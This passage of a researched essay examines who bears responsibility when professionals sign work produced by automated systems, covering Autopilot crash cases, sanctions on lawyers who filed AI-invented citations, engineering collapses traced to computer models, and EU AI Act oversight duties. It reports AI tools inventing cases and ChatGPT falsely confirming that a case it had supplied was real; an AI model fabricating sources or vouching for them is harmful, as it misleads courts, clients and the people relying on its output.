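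The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that punitive damages require grievous fault, but the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, which requires no fault. It relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art. Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because that ruling came at an earlier stage of a case and without comparable evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

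Even if the Eleventh Circuit accepts that Tesla deserved punishment, it may reduce the amount. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded against it, and that the Constitution allows no more than an equal amount:

| Limit | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $200.0m | $242.6m |
| Three times Tesla's compensatory share | $127.7m | $170.3m |
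| Equal to Tesla's compensatory share | $42.6m | $85.1m |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least apply the limit in the second row. Tesla pays its 33 per cent share of the losses in all three rows, so a cut in the punitive award would not change the principle that a maker and a supervisor can share the blame.

### The driver whom prosecutors charged alone

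In *People v. Riad*, a California criminal case, prosecutors charged the driver but not Tesla. On 29 December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin George Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad faced two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation.

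A Tesla engineer testified at an earlier hearing that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the wheel. Nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad thus appears to have passed Tesla's test for attention without actually supervising the car.

A criminal court decides whether the person charged is guilty, rather than dividing fault by percentage as the Miami jury did. A manufacturer's contribution to a crash does not excuse a driver whose gross negligence also helped cause it. Because Riad entered a plea, no jury considered how much Autopilot's design had contributed.

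### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little real control over it, which protects the technology and its maker.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. She argues that automation had left them little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in the worst conditions.

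McGee fits that description poorly. He had eleven seconds, a clear view and a working brake, and he had chosen to override the speed limit that Autopilot set. A jury could reasonably assign him most of the fault. He stopped paying attention partly through his own choices and, if the plaintiffs are right, partly because the car allowed it. The jury still rejected Tesla's defence, which would have made McGee a crumple zone, and Tesla now owes far more than its third of the losses.

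*Riad* looks closer to Elish's pattern because only the driver faced punishment, but Riad, too, could have braked. Elish's idea applies best when a supervisor has neither the time nor the information to step in. The drivers in both Tesla cases had enough of each, and the harder question is whether anyone should have expected them to keep watching.

The Miami result also depended on who was hurt. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out, and most states give nothing to a claimant who bears most of the fault. If McGee had died and his family had sued in one of those states, the same finding that he was 67 per cent at fault would have meant Tesla owed them nothing for its 33 per cent.

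## Lawyers who sign filings drafted by AI

Courts have left lawyers very little room to rely on a brief drafted by AI without checking it, because a lawyer has until the filing deadline to look up every case it cites, while a driver using Autopilot may have only seconds to catch its mistake. Courts enforce this duty to check through sign-off, the formal act by which a professional takes responsibility for work.

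### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in an American federal trial court. By presenting the document, the lawyer certifies that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believes a false citation can still violate the rule.

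In England, solicitors and barristers owe the court a duty that overrides their duty to the client. They must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and may put forward only arguments that are properly arguable. If lawyers may have broken these duties, judges can summon them to a *Hamid* hearing, named after a 2012 immigration case, and can refer them to their regulator.

### Mata v. Avianca

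Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply using ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the reply without reading any of the cases it cited, six of which did not exist.

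Avianca's lawyers soon told the court that they could not find several of the cases. A few minutes on a legal database would have shown whether the cases existed, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the reply. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered them to produce the opinions, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes, but this was not an independent check because ChatGPT had also supplied the case.

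In *Mata v. Avianca* (S.D.N.Y. 2023), Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He also made the lawyers write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

Because Castel was acting on his own initiative, the standard in his court required him to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it in LoDuca's signing without any inquiry and in what both men did when challenged. He wrote that they might have avoided sanctions if they had told the truth promptly (Ambrogi, 2023, *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*).

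### Ayinde v Haringey

Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless, challenged Haringey council in London over its failure to house him. His law centre instructed a barrister, Sarah Forey, who cited five cases that did not exist. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

Two senior judges then considered her conduct together with that of a solicitor in a claim for about £90 million against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 authorities cited in that case, 18 did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI, and the solicitor, unusually, had relied on it.

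In the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the judges referred the barrister, Forey, and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. Forey denied using AI and said that real cases supported the same points, comparing her error to mislabelling a tin that contained the right product. The judges rejected that comparison. They thought her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but did not start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. They also warned that future hearings would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

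### Supervisors and signatories

The Upper Tribunal took up that warning in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration case decided in November 2025. A solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, had filed a claim drafted by his brother, a junior caseworker, without checking it, and several citations were false. Rasheed said that staff at his firm had no access to AI, but the tribunal pointed out that anyone with Google had it. The judges had asked Google's AI the same question about a non-existent case in slightly different words, and each time it named a different panel of judges as having decided the case.

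The tribunal referred Rasheed to his regulator. It held that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor has also failed to train the junior. The tribunal now requires the lawyer to confirm on its claim form that each authority exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the point made.

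The Ninth Circuit, an American appeal court, reached a similar result in *LNU v. Blanche* in June 2026. Mike Sethi had signed asylum briefs written by law graduates who were not yet licensed. His firm banned AI, but no licensed lawyer there had read the cases cited. Two of the cases did not exist, and the briefs misdescribed or misquoted several others. The government's lawyers did not point out the fake cases in their reply.

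Sethi called the fake citations typographical errors. His colleague William Rounds, who argued the appeal, told the judges three times that nobody had used AI before conceding that it was possible. Although their clients won the appeal, the court fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, mainly because of these denials. It held that a lawyer who signs a filing attests to having personally reviewed it and the authorities it cites, whatever tools the drafters used. Neither the ban on AI nor the delegation was an excuse.

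Judges do not always fine supervisors. In April a California judge fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to oversee a lawyer at his firm, which Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes as rare. According to the order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a supervising lawyer should at least read every pleading and check its citations. A Delaware judge found that a local lawyer had broken the conduct rules but fined only his two colleagues. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

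### What the count leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about material that AI invented. It held 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 after an update on 10 October 2026. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives a total of more than 2,293, which is probably the most recent figure.

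Most of the 2,293 entries do not record a professional sanction against a lawyer. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction, and many of the rest ended in a warning or a fine.

The database also omits false citations that nobody noticed, or that an opponent noticed but the judge did not discuss. There could be many undetected cases, since opponents and judges miss fakes too. In *Payne v. State*, one of Charlotin's entries, invented cases got into a Georgia trial judge's own order. The state's Supreme Court vacated the order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database also does not count the AI-assisted filings that were correct, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

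### Why the rule is strict

Confirming that a case exists takes about a minute, and in England the National Archives' database of judgments is free. Suppose, with invented figures, that a brief cites 30 cases and a lawyer's time costs £200 an hour. Checking that all the cases exist then costs £100. If the AI system invents one citation in 100, the brief has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one fake. If such a brief costs the court, the opponent and the client a total of £10,000, the expected harm is about £2,600. That is far more than the cost of checking, so Hand's formula requires the check.

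At one invented citation in 10,000, the expected harm falls to about £30, and the formula no longer requires the lawyer to review the cited authorities. The Ninth Circuit's rule still requires the lawyer who signs to have reviewed them personally. That would look excessive for a very reliable tool if invented cases were the only danger, since software can now detect them for almost nothing.

Checking that a case exists is easier than checking that it supports the point it is cited for. An AI system can cite a real case for something the case did not decide, and the Ninth Circuit thinks these errors may prove more dangerous than invented cases because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. The court cites a study in which two research products sold to lawyers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of test questions. The tests were run in 2024, so they are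 weak evidence about current products. Lawyers can catch these errors by reading each case, which the court requires whether or not anyone used AI. At 15 minutes a case, reading the 30 cases would take seven and a half hours.

A written policy does not guarantee that anyone does this reading. Williams recounts that in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, one firm's lawyer filed invented citations even though the firm's policy required independent verification. The other side had also filed some. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

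### A million documents

Before trial, each side usually has to search its files for documents the other side is entitled to see. A large company may have millions of files, so the lawyer who signs for the search is more like an engineer or auditor approving work that nobody could redo.

Rule 11 does not apply to the search for documents in discovery. Rule 26(g) does, and it also requires a signature after a reasonable inquiry, but courts do not read it as requiring someone to read every document. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails, Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve software that learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are relevant. The claimants objected that the defence lawyers could not certify such a search as complete. Peck replied that the certificate of completeness applies to a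 party's initial disclosures, not to its search for documents, and that the rules do not require perfection. He also noted evidence that such software can be at least as accurate as people reading every document.

An English judge approved the same method in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where about three million documents remained after the parties had removed duplicates.

Lawyers usually measure such a search by its recall, the share of the relevant documents that the software finds, and its precision, the share of the software's selections that are relevant. To estimate recall, they read a random sample of what the software rejected. The protocol in *Da Silva Moore* used samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate a proportion to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

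Suppose software searches a million documents and selects 60,000, of which 48,000 are relevant. Lawyers read 2,400 of the 940,000 it rejected and find 12 relevant ones, or 0.5 per cent:

| | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents missed | 4,700 | 2,700 to 8,200 |
| Recall | 91% | 85% to 95% |

At 60 documents an hour, the sample takes 40 hours to read. Reading everything the software rejected would take almost 16,000.

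A court order in an American chicken price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), treated recall of about 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate search, though not proof of one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or repeated what they already had. A sample is a poor way to judge this, because it would almost certainly miss a single decisive email among 940,000.

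The same test works for a newer AI model that sorts documents, because the test depends only on which documents the model selected and rejected. It works less well for a summary. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, distinguishes errors that are visible in the output, such as a fake citation, from omissions. If an AI summary of a 500-page medical record leaves out one allergic reaction, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. The lawyer would have to read the record to find it, and the summary was meant to save that work.

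Williams thinks the statistical methods used for document searches do not apply to AI summaries, because a summary is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a fixed collection. That is right about any one summary, but a firm could have lawyers read 200 records in full, measure how often the AI summaries omitted something important, and use that rate to decide which work to give the system.

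Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task, and earlier testing can justify checking less. Williams objects that lawyers have almost no such tests to rely on. Results from short documents may not hold for long ones, and a supplier can change the model without changing its name.

### The verification-value paradox

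Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI is met by a corresponding increase in the need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. He bases this on lawyers' duties to be honest and to serve the court, and on AI systems' lack of transparency and lack of connection to reality. He calls this claim a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

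One reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument lacks robust new evidence and amounts to saying AI is sometimes helpful and sometimes not. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the tension for core legal work but points out that low-stakes tasks need little checking.

The argument may also count work that the lawyer had to do anyway. Suppose that preparing a brief without AI takes 20 hours: 8 to find the cases, 7.5 to read them, and 4.5 to write the text. With an AI draft, the lawyer still reads the cases and spends 3 hours correcting the text, for a total of 10.5 hours, which saves 9.5. But if the lawyer also has to repeat the search in case the AI system missed an important authority, the saving drops to 1.5 hours. The paradox is therefore strongest when the danger is that the AI system left something out.

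It is weakest for large document searches. A sample of about 2,400 documents is nearly as informative for a set of ten million as for one million, so checking takes barely more work as the software searches more documents.

Lawyers may also respond to the burden of checking by skipping it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that sanctions prevent this, because they now make skipping the check worse for a lawyer than doing it. Vaquill's figures cast some doubt on this. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, and the median payment was $3,000. But more lawyers were using AI, so the share who check may still have risen.

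### The Civil Justice Council's report

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents in October 2026. It decided against requiring lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, written arguments and other advocacy documents, or to name the tools they use. Lawyers remain responsible for these documents under their existing duties, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

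Witnesses would face stricter rules. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that a witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, so that the evidence is in their own words. An expert could use AI for the substance of a report but would have to disclose enough about it for the other side to test the evidence. The difference makes sense because nobody can check a witness's memory in a database the way they can look up a case.

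None of this is in force yet. The council asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to draft a practice direction, which would also set out the existing sanctions for misusing AI. It called for urgent work on guidance for people who represent themselves. Any guidance on AI in document searches will depend on a separate group that is already reviewing the disclosure rules.

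## Engineers, auditors and directors who sign work they cannot redo

The law lets engineers, auditors and directors sign without redoing the underlying work, on different conditions for each. Unlike a lawyer, who can look up every case that a brief cites, an engineer who approves the design of a stadium roof cannot repeat the computer's analysis by hand. An auditor cannot read every entry in a large company's accounts, and a director usually lacks the time and training to redo the audit.

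### Responsible charge

A licensed engineer in the United States takes responsibility for plans by sealing them. State rules generally allow this only if the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), made up of the state licensing boards, defines the term in its model law as direct control and personal supervision. *Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), adds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

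Engineers do not have to do every calculation themselves. NSPE's ethics board, which gives opinions on hypothetical cases, decided around 1990 that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided design. In a 1998 case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM that promised to design any construction project "no matter your design experience", and began offering services in a field they had never worked in. The board called that unethical because a program that could do an engineer's calculations still could not replace the engineer's judgement.

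The board applied the same reasoning to AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to a site. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look, despite never having used the design tool. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board held that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans. It accepted the engineer's checking of the report but objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out citations. The board also concluded that engineers do not have to tell clients about their use of AI unless the contract requires it.

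NSPE compares using AI to directing an intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the output, and understand it before accepting it. That fits the definition of responsible charge. But the board was more lenient about the report, which the AI system drafted and the engineer checked afterwards. Careful checking after the fact seems to be enough for a report, though it is not supposed to be enough for drawings.

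State boards differ on how thoroughly engineers must check AI output. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like any other software that a licensee must oversee and review. North Carolina's board goes further in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requiring the engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". An engineer could meet that test by confirming an AI system's beam design with conventional software, but could not meet it if only AI could produce the result.

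NCEES adopted a looser rule in 2025, calling for "independent checks" of AI outputs before engineers use them. Idaho's board sent that statement to its licensees in January 2026, noting that it was not part of state law (Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026)). Two well-known failures show what such a check must do.

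### The Hartford Civic Center roof

At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 83 feet under heavy snow. About five thousand basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

The roof was a steel frame measuring 300 by 360 feet, with two layers of horizontal bars joined by diagonals. Its engineers had departed from standard practice to save money and used advanced computer analysis to verify the design. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reports that the engineers' model included the two layers and the main diagonals but left out the intermediate bars. The model applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although posts also pressed on the bars between them. The engineers had also underestimated the frame's weight by about 20 per cent.

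The worst mistake concerned bracing. The designer and the software both assumed that the top bars had support every 4.57 metres, according to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*. The bars along the edges had effective support only every 9.14 metres. A slender bar under compression fails by buckling, which means bowing sideways, and the textbook formula for the load that causes this is:

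buckling load = π² × E × I ÷ L²

E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between supports. Doubling L cuts the load the bar can carry to a quarter, though thicker bars lose somewhat less. The engineer could have checked one edge bar in minutes and found a serious problem, but only by taking L from the connections as built. Using the computer model's figure for L would have repeated the model's mistake.

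Inspectors also reported excessive sagging while the frame was still on the ground. Once workers had lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay. The measurements showed that the roof was not behaving as the model predicted, although they did not identify the fault.

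The city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates, concluded that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. The outer top bars on the east and west sides were overloaded by 852 per cent. The roof fell under a total load of 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the load it should have been able to carry. The investigators found that the designer would have detected the weakness if the model had included the missing bars and loads. A second firm agreed that gross design errors were to blame but thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld.

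Hartford had not required the independent design review it usually required for large projects, and the construction manager had refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work. The parties settled after six years, so no court decided whether the engineers had been reasonable to trust the computer.

### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, into a fjord to fit its deck. They heard a loud bang and then rushing water, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was injured, but *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

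The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Seawater filled the small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, and pressed on their walls. To calculate the forces, the engineers used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and works out how each affects its neighbours. They used 23,000 pieces, but their model put the shear around the tricells, the force tending to slice a wall from its support, at only 53 per cent of the correct value, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported. The program, NASTRAN, was popular, according to an extract from a report by the research institute SINTEF.

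NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, shows how to find the shear by hand. The wall behaves like a beam held at both ends, with water pressing evenly along it. By symmetry, each end carries half the load:

shear at each end = pressure × span ÷ 2

The wall in the exercise spans 5 metres. It failed under about 65 metres of water, which exerts a pressure of roughly 650 kilonewtons per square metre. A strip of wall one metre high therefore carries 3,250 kilonewtons, and each end takes 1,625. An analysis that found 53 per cent of that end force would give about 860 kilonewtons. NAFEMS thinks the engineers did not do this check.

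It might not have saved the platform by itself, because the engineers had also overestimated the wall's strength. The wall needed to withstand 70 metres of water, or 105 with a normal safety margin. Collins and colleagues report that the design code's formula predicted failure at 120 metres, so an engineer who corrected the shear force and then applied the formula might still have approved the wall. Statoil, the platform's operator, also concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the correct forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. But an engineer who found a force nearly twice the computer's figure would have had good reason to examine that joint.

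The engineers checked some of the results by hand, at places the software had identified as critical. The software did not identify the ends of the tricell walls because it had underestimated the force and overestimated the strength. A person who reviews only what a program flags will miss the errors that keep it from flagging a problem.

Statoil's investigators considered 24 other causes before blaming the computer analysis, the badly detailed steel reinforcement and the failure to design the joint separately. They found few independent evaluations of the computer's results and said internal controls at the builder and a subcontractor should have caught the errors. The builder's own inquiry agreed, and full-scale tests confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

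Finding every flaw in the software would have taken too long, with lost gas production costing perhaps $1 million a day. The engineers therefore designed the replacement by hand, using methods from twenty years earlier. They had finished the design and built most of the structure by the time new computer results were available, and the replacement worked.

### Trusting a calculation nobody can repeat

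Together, the two failures suggest four checks. None is sufficient alone:

| Check | Hartford | Sleipner |
|---|---|---|
| Use a validated program | Little help, because the model was wrong | Tests on real walls could have exposed the strength formula |
| Check the inputs | Missing bars, misplaced loads and an underestimated weight | A poor model of the area around the tricells |
| Make a simple independent estimate | The buckling load of one edge bar | The shear at the end of one wall |
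| Have a second engineer review the design | The city did not require it | Internal controls missed the errors |

Validating forensic software, like validating an engineering program, cannot show that someone has described a particular case correctly. A second engineer also adds little by rerunning the same model. The review is useful if that engineer questions the assumptions or builds a separate model.

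The independent estimate can be quite rough, because the safety margin covers errors too small for the estimate to reveal. With a safety factor of 1.5, the program has to underestimate a force by a third before the margin disappears. An estimate within 20 per cent of the true force would then be at least a fifth above the program's figure, and in Sleipner's case at least half above it.

This depends on keeping the margin. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski's warning that computers let designers make every part as light as the rules allow, which leaves little room for error. Sleipner's designers specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. They had good reason to save weight because the base had to float, but such precision made sense only if the calculated forces were right.

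### Directors and section 141(e)

Company directors rely mostly on people. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers directors who rely on an outside adviser without repeating the adviser's work, if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise.

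Directors must still rely on something of substance. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved a sale of the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had seen no valuation study, and the chief executive's 20-minute talk did not explain how he arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court explained how shareholders can overcome the protection directors get for relying on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

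### WorldCom and the section 11 defence

When a company sells securities to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes its directors and underwriters, among others, liable for material false statements in the registration statement. Underwriters are the banks that sell the securities. Both groups can defend themselves by showing that they took enough care, but how much is enough depends on who made the statement:

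| Part of the document | What a director or underwriter must show |
|---|---|
| Statements made on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts | No reasonable ground to think them untrue, and no belief that they were |
| Everything else, including unaudited accounts | A reasonable investigation, and a reasonable belief that the statements were true |

The difference mattered when WorldCom, an American telephone company, collapsed in 2002. WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. Its executives secretly recorded some of those costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. The company first put the improper transfers at over $3.8 billion, and its eventual restatement contained about $76 billion of adjustments.

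Investors who bought WorldCom's bonds in 2000 and 2001 sued the banks that underwrote them, among others. The banks said that they were entitled to trust the audited accounts, and that WorldCom's executives had deceived both them and the auditor, Arthur Andersen. The investors replied that the banks had barely investigated and had ignored red flags. In Cote (2004), *In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, the judge, Denise Cote, largely rejected the banks' request to decide the case in their favour without a trial.

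Cote held that underwriters' reliance on audited accounts "may not be blind", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer Rose (2005). An underwriter who sees a red flag about the accounts' reliability cannot rely on the audit alone. WorldCom reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on carrying calls than its main competitors did, and Cote left a jury to decide whether this was a red flag that should have made the banks look further. The banks also had comfort letters from Andersen for the unaudited accounts, but she held that these did not make the figures an expert's statement, so the banks still had to show a reasonable investigation. The banks settled before a jury could decide, and J.P. Morgan alone agreed to pay $2 billion.

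The banks could compare the ratio with competitors' ratios, much as the engineer could make an independent estimate. The comparison took only published figures and some arithmetic, but it could not prove fraud, because an efficient company may also have lower costs. The law required the banks to respond if an ordinary comparison gave them reason to doubt the audit, but it did not require them to redo it.

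### Audit rules on automated tools

Auditors now use software to examine every transaction in an account instead of a sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets American audit standards, updated its rules for such tools in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they will first cover the 2026 accounts.

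According to Lynn (2024) on TheCorporateCounsel.net, an auditor who uses software to pick out suspicious items must investigate whether those items, individually or together, indicate errors or weak controls. Suppose an error of $5 million would matter to investors and the software finds 400 suspicious sales of $20,000 each. Each sale is too small to matter alone, but together they total $8 million.

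The auditor must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor, such as a customer's order. A test used for two purposes must achieve both. The PCAOB chose general principles that could adapt to new technology rather than specific rules for AI.

These rules deal well with items that the software flags, but errors it does not flag remain a problem. Software that reads the whole ledger can confirm that the entries add up, but they can add up even when the company has wrongly labelled a cost as an investment. To check the label, the auditor needs evidence from outside the ledger, such as the contract behind the payment.

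The PCAOB did not want to discourage auditors from using the software. Its chair at the time, Erica Williams, warned in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that some auditors might avoid the software, even where it would produce better evidence, because they were unsure what the old standards allowed.

### Is AI a program or an expert?

If an AI system is like a calculation program, the person who signs must control the work and make the four checks. If it is like an outside expert, the person can rely on it without investigating until a red flag appears. The second rule is much more convenient for the user, particularly for a director who wants advice on a subject that no one on the board understands.

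The legal reasons for trusting experts do not apply well to AI. Section 141(e) protects reliance on advice from a "person", so it probably does not cover a director who asks a chatbot directly. If an officer uses AI to prepare a report, the director may be able to rely on the officer. Under section 11, an expert must consent to being named and can be sued over the statement. Andersen could lose its reputation and licence, and investors could sue it. An AI system has no licence and cannot be sued, so treating it as an expert would reduce the user's duty without making anyone else responsible for the advice.

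NSPE's comparison of AI to an intern avoids this problem. Engineers may delegate work to interns, but an intern's unchecked opinion does not count as expert authority under section 141(e) or section 11. The engineer who seals the work still has to direct and understand it.

Treating AI as a program is therefore safer, but AI differs from an ordinary calculation program. Finite element analysis follows known equations, and an engineer can divide the structure into smaller pieces to see whether the answer settles. In NAFEMS's exercise, some results changed by more than 10 per cent before settling. A model trained on data has no equivalent test to show that it is approaching the right answer. The engineer therefore has to rely more on an independent estimate, which is of little use for finding omissions. No rough calculation would have revealed the missing safety features in the environmental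 engineer's plans. The engineer needed to compare the plans with the regulations themselves, not with a list that the same AI system had produced.

NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This may make AI more like an expert, because a user could rely on a qualified person who had taken responsibility for the system, much as engineers rely on each other's sealed work. That person would still need a way to vouch for answers the system had not yet given. An NSPE working group was still gathering views on engineers' obligations, including those for AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, when it publicised NSPE's October 2026 event, *AI and the Licensed Engineer*.

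## The European duty to have humans oversee high-risk AI

An engineer can seal a design because they directed the work and could have changed it. The European Union's AI Act requires comparable control over high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or identify faces. It splits the duty between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

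### What the provider builds and the deployer assigns

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

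1. understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
2. "remain aware" of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
5. stop it safely.

The second item names a psychological tendency, which legislation rarely does, but it requires only awareness of that tendency. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or belief, so a loan officer who knows about automation bias can still overrely on a system by accepting a bad score at the end of a long afternoon.

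Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when a system like a credit scorer helps make decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Horizon defendants badly needed such records, but Article 26 does not oblige the deployer to show them to the person affected.

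Companies may treat the oversight duty as paperwork. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether that person has the time to do it or the power to overrule the system.

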